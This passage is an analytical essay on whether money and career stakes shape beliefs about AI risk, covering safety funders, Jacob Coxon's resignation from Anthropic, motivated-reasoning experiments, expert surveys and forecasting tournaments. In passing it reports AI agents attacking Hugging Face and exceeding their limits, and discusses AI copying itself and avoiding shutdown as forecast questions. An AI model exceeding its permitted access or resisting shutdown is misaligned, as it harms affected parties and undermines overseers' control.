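Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". It became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found that strange, and its money has come mainly from Facebook shares. It expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. Coefficient would therefore still have plenty to do if AI proved harmless, but an AI safety group that relies on its grants might not.

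Donors could lead a safety advocate to overestimate the danger from AI and underestimate the danger from Anthropic. The beliefs that AI might kill everyone and that Anthropic is the best company to build it suit both donors who fear AI and Anthropic shareholders. If money strongly shapes opinion, these two beliefs should often occur together in groups that depend on money from both.

Some of Tallinn's grantees don't hold that view. In 2025 his fund recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A year later the Center published the MisAnthropic Statement. Tallinn told Semafor that he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing what Anthropic does. He also said governments should cap the computing power companies may use to train new models. Such a cap could easily reduce the value of his own shares.

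Tallinn can afford to lose that money, and the Center has several donors, but a small group with one donor has less freedom. If Dan Hendrycks is right that fear of losing funding kept some organisations from signing the statement, Anthropic's wealth may already be discouraging criticism.

### Safety researchers on company payrolls

Many skilled safety researchers work for the frontier AI companies, which pay them partly in shares. Such a researcher needs AI to be dangerous enough to justify her team, but not so dangerous that the company should close. She may also enjoy training and studying large models, which a ban would stop her from doing. It would suit her if the research she already likes turned out to be the best way to make AI safe.

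AI companies also fund outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and testing, has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Access to AI companies can matter as much as money. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Redwood chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at its offices. Redwood had its grant from Coefficient, so it did not need OpenAI's money. But a group that studies the newest models needs companies to give it access, and a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back, so even a well-funded investigator has a reason to be tactful.

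These pressures haven't kept every employee quiet. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and still led alignment science at Anthropic afterwards. His conclusion is uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares, though it doesn't require him to leave his job.

### Whether belief came before the money

Safety advocates reply that people who want money have better options. Someone who can train language models could earn far more at an AI company than at a charity, especially counting shares. A researcher who turns down the higher pay probably means what she says about AI.

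The reply is strongest for engineers. A campaigner, writer or policy analyst may have no such offer, and a job in AI safety may be the best-paid and most prestigious one available to them. The reply also doesn't apply to safety researchers inside the companies, who can pursue the mission while owning shares in their employer.

Defenders also say that funders choose people who already hold the view. Yudkowsky was warning about AI before he met Tallinn, and he persuaded Tallinn of the danger. Tallinn's later grants to MIRI therefore can't explain why Yudkowsky first came to fear AI, although they may have made it easier for him to keep working on it.

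Berger's history is less clear evidence that careers shape belief. He joined what became Coefficient more than a decade ago to work on global health, and was somewhat sceptical of its interest in AI. He now thinks its early bets on AI safety look prescient. Advances in AI since then could have changed a careful person's mind, but so could spending those years at an organisation that took the danger seriously, which he now runs.

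Grants would affect who works on AI safety even if they never changed anyone's beliefs. A donor who funds only applicants worried about AI will fill the field with worried people, much as an AI company will employ mostly unworried people if those who are alarmed refuse to join. Donors can partly correct for this by paying capable sceptics, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2023 essay prizes, but a few prizes are a small correction when believers receive salaries for years.

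### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's warning was a forecast. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to win would force companies to cut corners. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He worried about systems that could improve themselves faster than people could supervise them, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. International Business Times Australia's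 *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects these remarks.

He also told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim that people building AI fear it, but it doesn't show that they are right.

David Sacks argued that an advocacy network had promoted Coxon's resignation. Alexander Muse makes the fullest version of this case in his partisan newsletter, Amuse on X, where he objects that Coxon revealed no hidden document or incident. Muse writes that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so someone must have briefed the paper. Citing an investigator, Parker Thayer, he says the first three people to share the thread with comments did so within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI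 Futures Project. Another early sharer worked on AI safety at Coefficient.

These timings come from Sacks's side of the argument, but Tallinn's fund confirms part of what Muse says about money. Its 2025 list includes $516,000 for Encode AI and just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, about a quarter of which depended on other donors giving too. Muse also counts $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, but he names a different organisation as Wildeford's. So at least two of the three advocates worked for groups that shared a donor, who had been an early investor in Anthropic.

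Sacks went further, suggesting that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave this way. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he had worked with no one. Muse reports that Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, but concedes that this would fit either story. An early scholarship might mean only that Coxon was interested in the subject before he worked in the industry.

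Coxon's finances don't suggest that he was paid to help Anthropic, since he gave up his shares in the company by leaving after only four months. The reports of this cover only Anthropic, so it's unclear whether he holds shares in OpenAI, where he spent most of the three years. He also has rewards of the sort Ng describes, because he gained a huge audience and the safety community would probably welcome him if he wanted a new career.

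Muse finds it suspicious that three professional advocates were all watching a little-used account on a Tuesday evening. His own timeline offers an innocent explanation, because anyone who saw the newspaper's story had 18 minutes' notice. Coxon may also have told people in advance. Wilcox claims a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. If so, Coxon had help with publicity, as many people do when they make a public statement.

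The shared donor is weak evidence of coordination. If one donor supported four-fifths of the groups in a field, three groups chosen at random would all share that donor about half the time. Advocates for the same cause also tend to follow the same news and share the same posts. Muse acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. The overlap still matters to a reader who saw several safety groups endorse Coxon within minutes and took this as independent confirmation. The groups had believed much the same thing before he resigned, and his posts gave them no new way to test it.

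## Whether stakes change beliefs: experiments and surveys

When several advocates share a donor and a view, the donor may have shaped the view, or may have picked people who already held it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning stakes at random. People on each side then start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference comes from the stake.

### How taking a side changes judgement

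In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments based on a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each participant played the motorcyclist or the driver, read the same evidence, and tried to negotiate a settlement with someone in the other role. Delay cost both of them money, and if they couldn't agree, a judge's decision determined how much the driver paid.

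Before negotiating, participants guessed what the judge would award and earned a bonus if they came close. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than those playing the driver. Neither side had reason to bluff, since their opponents never saw the guesses.

In another version, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the evidence. Of these, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of pairs who knew their roles from the start. The roles seem to have affected people mainly while they read, by changing which facts struck them as important. If the same is true of AI, it matters whether someone examined the arguments about risk before or after acquiring a stake. Dario Amodei was discussing superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry. An employee who first hears the arguments at work, with shares already promised, is like a participant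 who knows her role before reading the evidence.

Telling participants about the bias did not help, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failed negotiations from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. Members of each AI community readily diagnose motivated reasoning in the other, but on this evidence, doing so does little to protect them from it.

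Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague also studied people with real stakes. They asked leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list the districts most comparable to their own. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned about $700 a year more than those in the districts the boards listed. Nobody assigned these leaders to their sides, but the pattern is what the laboratory results would predict.

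For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion shortly before they speak. The economists asked debaters what they privately believed and paid them for accurate answers. Debaters' beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that it was right. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard opposing arguments for an hour, and even when the economists offered ten times as much for accuracy.

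The debaters knew their side had been assigned at random, had held it for minutes, and would probably argue the opposite in another round. A lobbyist for an AI company or a safety group may argue one side for years. That could produce a larger effect, though a long career also gives people more time to encounter contrary evidence. The experiments make it likely that stakes and advocacy shift beliefs about AI in both communities, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

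### Who pays for the research

In medicine, where the stakes are larger, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, published their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Sponsored studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. If 50 out of 100 non-sponsored studies reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

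Sponsored studies did as well as others on the usual checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the difference. But a company can get favorable published results from careful trials by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also be good at choosing drugs that work. None of this requires scientists to change their minds, so the review is better evidence that money affects what gets published than that it affects what researchers believe. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less well in sponsored studies than in others, which looks more like motivated reasoning.

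Studies of AI have mostly documented researchers' financial ties to industry without measuring the effects of those ties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. It found that more than half of the professors working on AI ethics whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

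To repeat Lundh and colleagues' comparison for AI, researchers would need many studies of one question, such as how often a model deceives its users. The studies should have different sponsors, including safety donors. A company would prefer to find little deception, while a donor who fears AI may find an alarming result more interesting. If both kinds of funding affect results, the results of independent studies should fall in between.

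### A small survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared the opinions of safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and he reached a few more people in other ways, for a total of 111 respondents. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

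| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

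The responses to the statement about overstated risks fit the idea that people believe what suits their employer, but the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence. Field classes 9.3 per cent of respondents as safety researchers and 16.3 per cent as industry, which would be about 10 and 18 people out of 111. The averages seem to come from even fewer. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, including 1.57, which ten whole-number ratings can't produce. The industry averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth. So the table probably compares about 7 safety researchers with about 14 people from industry.

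The difference of 0.30 between industry and academics on overstated risks means little. With groups this small and answers this varied, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. The other statements don't consistently support the money theory either. People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

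The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be explained by chance. But most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety usually think AI is dangerous before they arrive, so their answers would look the same whether or not the fellowship had influenced them.

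Field thinks a better explanation for the disagreement is that many experts don't know the arguments. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated. He also asked about scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

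Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but he reports a correlation of only −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated. Knowledge of the term therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Low concern could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Including the safety fellows would also create some correlation by itself, because they know the vocabulary and worry about the risks.

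In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have raised concern. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the passages had any effect. The test was weak because a passage takes five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

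The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. An optimist could therefore argue the reverse theory, that ignorance of how AI works causes alarm, but the evidence for it is no better than for the original.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that also analysed the Maes-Garreau law, has run four much larger surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the latest, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average of 1,489 answers was 18 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, as reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the researchers contacted took part. According to Astral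 Codex Ten, 72 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, one version of this question produced an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The median has apparently doubled since then, while the average has hardly moved. People tend to give round numbers like 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the latest survey, over half did. Researchers may have become a little more worried, but probably not twice as worried.

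Few of these researchers fit neatly into either community. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

The surveys provide less evidence about employers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, reports that in 2023 researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5 per cent. This counts against the idea that industry researchers generally dismiss the danger, but the two medians could still differ a good deal. "Industry" is also a poor measure of a stake in AI companies, because it can include both a bank researcher with no AI shares and an early employee of Anthropic.

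This weakens Astral Codex Ten's claim that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. Most respondents were academics, so the survey shows that many people without AI company salaries are worried. Showing that they are equally worried would require comparing their answers with those of staff at the frontier companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly asks a panel of experts, called LEAP, new questions about AI. *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also finds that the median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies do.

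Experts on the panel nevertheless disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Profession therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement. But these forecasts mostly concern how fast AI will advance, and a stake could change how dangerous someone thinks AI is without changing how fast they expect it to advance. The company leaders have the most money at stake and expect the most progress, though people who expect rapid progress are also the most likely to found an AI company.

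### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. For instance, a researcher might see a 50 per cent chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they do. Her overall estimate of the danger would be 5 per cent, but a headline could report 10 per cent.

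Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the common criticism that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as the whole group, 5 per cent.

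That last result helps to show that activists did not produce the headline figure, but it also makes the figure less informative. Someone who has to put a number on a question they have barely considered may choose 5 per cent because it sounds cautious. A different format can produce a very different number. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, cited by AI Impacts, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means a tiny chance would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5.

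Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not name extinction. AI Impacts criticises this survey for its 4 per cent response rate, well below the 15 per cent in its own 2023 survey. The two surveys' findings are still compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

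The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had advanced rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report at first wrongly described this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

The people who run the surveys have stakes too. Scientific American notes that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism. AI Impacts answers that it has had no trouble raising money for this work, so it has little reason to please donors, and that it spends much of the money paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't rule out the kind of bias Babcock and Loewenstein found, since their participants weren't trying to please anyone.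 The best protection is that the organisers published their questions, so critics like Dietterich could object to them.

### Selection and influence

Surveys can show that people with different employers hold different beliefs, but not why. People may choose an employer because of what they already believe (selection) or change their minds after they join (influence).

Selection alone can produce large differences in belief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event could influence them, their median estimate of the risk was about 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The audience differed from the researchers in other ways, and the question was not identical, but much of the gap probably arose because people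 who fear AI are more likely to attend an event about it.

Surveys of experts have the same problem. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisers could trace 163 to their own invitations or colleagues' nominations. The others volunteered or responded to appeals through professional networks. Selection can also favour optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

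An AI company's staff might be less worried than academics because worried people refuse to join or later leave, as critics of the industry suggest. Or the staff might have been as worried as academics when they joined and become calmer since. A survey taken on one day can't distinguish between these explanations.

How much to trust an individual employee depends on whether selection or influence explains the gap. If selection explains all of it, her opinion is as well founded as it was before she joined, and outsiders go wrong only if they treat the staff as a fair sample of experts. Consulting independent advisers would solve that problem. If influence explains the gap, her judgement has become less reliable, and anyone who wants to rely on it would have to ask what she thought before she was hired, or remove the stake, for example by barring safety evaluators from owning shares.

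Stories about individuals can't settle whether stakes change beliefs, because we may be least likely to hear about the people whose beliefs changed most. Kokotajlo kept his views when he stood to lose a fortune, but a colleague whose worries faded as his shares rose would have had no reason to resign and no story to tell reporters. Similarly, a safety researcher who gradually stops believing in the danger may quietly move to another job.

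### A study that could separate them

To separate selection from influence, researchers would have to question people both before and after they acquire a stake. They could survey applicants to AI companies and safety funders before the applicants heard back, then repeat the same questions every six months, including with people who were turned down or later left. A gap between future employees and other applicants would be evidence of selection if it appeared in the first survey, and of influence if it opened only after some of them had joined.

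Even then, money might not be the cause, because people inside an AI company also see unreleased models, talk to different colleagues and hear management's arguments every week. Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing employees who do the same job but own very different amounts of stock because of when they were hired. They could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. A funder could make this comparison more reliable by drawing lots among applicants with nearly equal scores.

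Estimates of the probability of extinction are hard to check and easy to skew, so researchers could instead pay participants for accurate predictions about the next year, such as whether a new model will pass a particular safety test. They could also test for motivated reasoning by giving participants two papers of similar quality, one alarming and one reassuring, and counting the flaws they find in each. If people who had just received AI shares began to find more flaws in the alarming paper, that would be hard to explain by selection.

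The study would also have to be much larger than Field's. A single survey would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one he found between industry and academics. Following the same people over time would require fewer, because researchers could compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Anthropic alone has enough employees, but they would have to trust that their employer would never see their answers.

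Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they report that these voters became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. The voters did not stand to gain personally from voting that way. Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

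Someone could run a similar experiment with shares in AI companies. The sums would be tiny compared with an early employee's holdings, so a null result would not rule out that money shapes beliefs in the industry. If the new shareholders became less worried about AI, researchers would still have to find out whether they had learned something about the companies or had started to avoid bad news.

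## Whether the communities listen to outsiders, and whose forecasts held up

If people avoid views that threaten something they have a stake in, we would expect them to work little with people who hold those views, not to be persuaded by good arguments, and to be surprised often by events. Researchers have looked for all three signs, but they have learned much more about people who worry about AI than about people who welcome it.

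### Who works with whom

The field closest to AI safety is AI ethics research on present harms. If safety researchers are in a bubble, these ethics researchers are among the most useful people they could be not hearing from.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Just under half of these papers used only safety terms, a similar share used only ethics terms, and about a tenth used both.

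Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, ignoring anyone with only one paper in the collection. Among the remaining 4,564 people, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within a single field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, roughly half would be. Ethics researchers stayed within their own field nearly as much as safety researchers did.

A small number of people connect the two fields. In 58 per cent of cases, the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher runs through one of the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, or about 46 people. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from a few scientists who write papers with a great many colleagues, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.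 A better sign of the divide is that chains of up to five links connect only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

The labels probably exaggerate the separation. They are based on the papers themselves, so writing a safety paper together makes both co-authors look more like safety researchers, and co-authors therefore tend to be placed in the same field. Half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields in their work. The published percentages are what one would get by assigning each of these people to one field, which would hide many researchers who work in both.

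Co-authorship also can't show who reads whom. A safety researcher might follow the ethics literature closely without ever writing a paper with an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. Their study left out preprints and forums such as LessWrong. They also didn't compare their result with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as two branches of medicine, so it is hard to say whether 83 per cent is unusual. Tests of what people know come closer to Nguyen's definition of a bubble. The wider AI field has gaps of its own by that measure, since most of the experts in Field's survey didn't know one of the safety community's central ideas.

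The same method would miss most technology optimists, because investors and officials rarely publish at AI conferences. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts their disagreements into questions of definition, fact, cause and morality. The podcast evidently gives its audience both views, but a study of arguments can't show whether the people making them listen to each other. The other evidence about whom optimists hear from is mostly anecdotal, like the report that Andreessen blocked Dwarkesh Patel. A researcher could get better evidence by counting how often optimists' newsletters and podcasts, and the safety community's forums, quote or invite their critics.

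### Eight weeks of argument

People can hear an opposing view without giving it any weight. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a joint study in which people who disagreed tried to find out what would change each side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the study in April and May 2023.

The institute found the eleven experts in the "concerned" group through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

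At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Each median had moved by a fifth, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

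Each group understood the other's arguments, though, and could summarise them well during the project and in later surveys. A community in a bubble should struggle to do this, so ignorance of the other side is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said real demonstrations would change their views. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing.

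Even this question would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. But the average can be small even when one answer would change someone's mind a lot. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will begin copying itself, and would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 5 per cent if it did. She expects her estimate to change very little on average, although the event would raise it fiftyfold. AI agents did exceed their limits in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but it isn't clear that this would count, because the question was about different abilities.

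The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. An experiment that resolved one group's doubts might therefore not change the other's views. Both communities argue constantly about AI's near-term effect on the economy, but evidence about it would change few people's minds about catastrophe.

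### Why they still disagreed

Despite their different headline forecasts, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar answers to some other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery.

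The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The Forecasting Research Institute traced some of these differences to basic assumptions about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The institute did not rule out motivated reasoning, and questioned how much these beliefs depend on explicit arguments, given how little the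 two groups converged.

For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This suggests that group membership influences people's views. If everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, good evidence may take a long time to have any effect.

In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader argued that the concerned group should have given the result more weight. If an argument can't persuade intelligent people with an excellent record of prediction, he wrote, it is probably not good enough. He added that superforecasters lose little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent, whereas safety advocates have an emotional stake in the danger. Another reader had already pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as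 before. The first reader accepted this, but said that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

The study is a limited test of either community. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, which probably excluded those who were easiest to persuade, and each group had only eleven members. The sceptics were mostly professional-standard forecasters with no obvious attachment to AI, so their behaviour reveals little about investors or company founders. Whether to defer to superforecasters about AI depends partly on how well they have predicted it.

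### The 2022 tournament

The adversarial collaboration followed a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

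By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI progress that took place:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
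| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more, which weakens the argument that their doubts about AI deserve special respect.

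The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both predictions were far too high. Someone who generally expects technology to advance quickly will appear more accurate about AI than about hydrogen, without necessarily understanding either one better than other forecasters do.

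Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but no better than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change, or someone who assumed that current trends would continue. Those assumptions had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

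### Forecasts made since then

Experts continued to underestimate AI after ChatGPT showed how quickly it could improve. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

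A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore expanded what AI could do by less than its score implies. It still met a forecast for 2030 several years early.

The panel's forecasts for 2026 fared similarly. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

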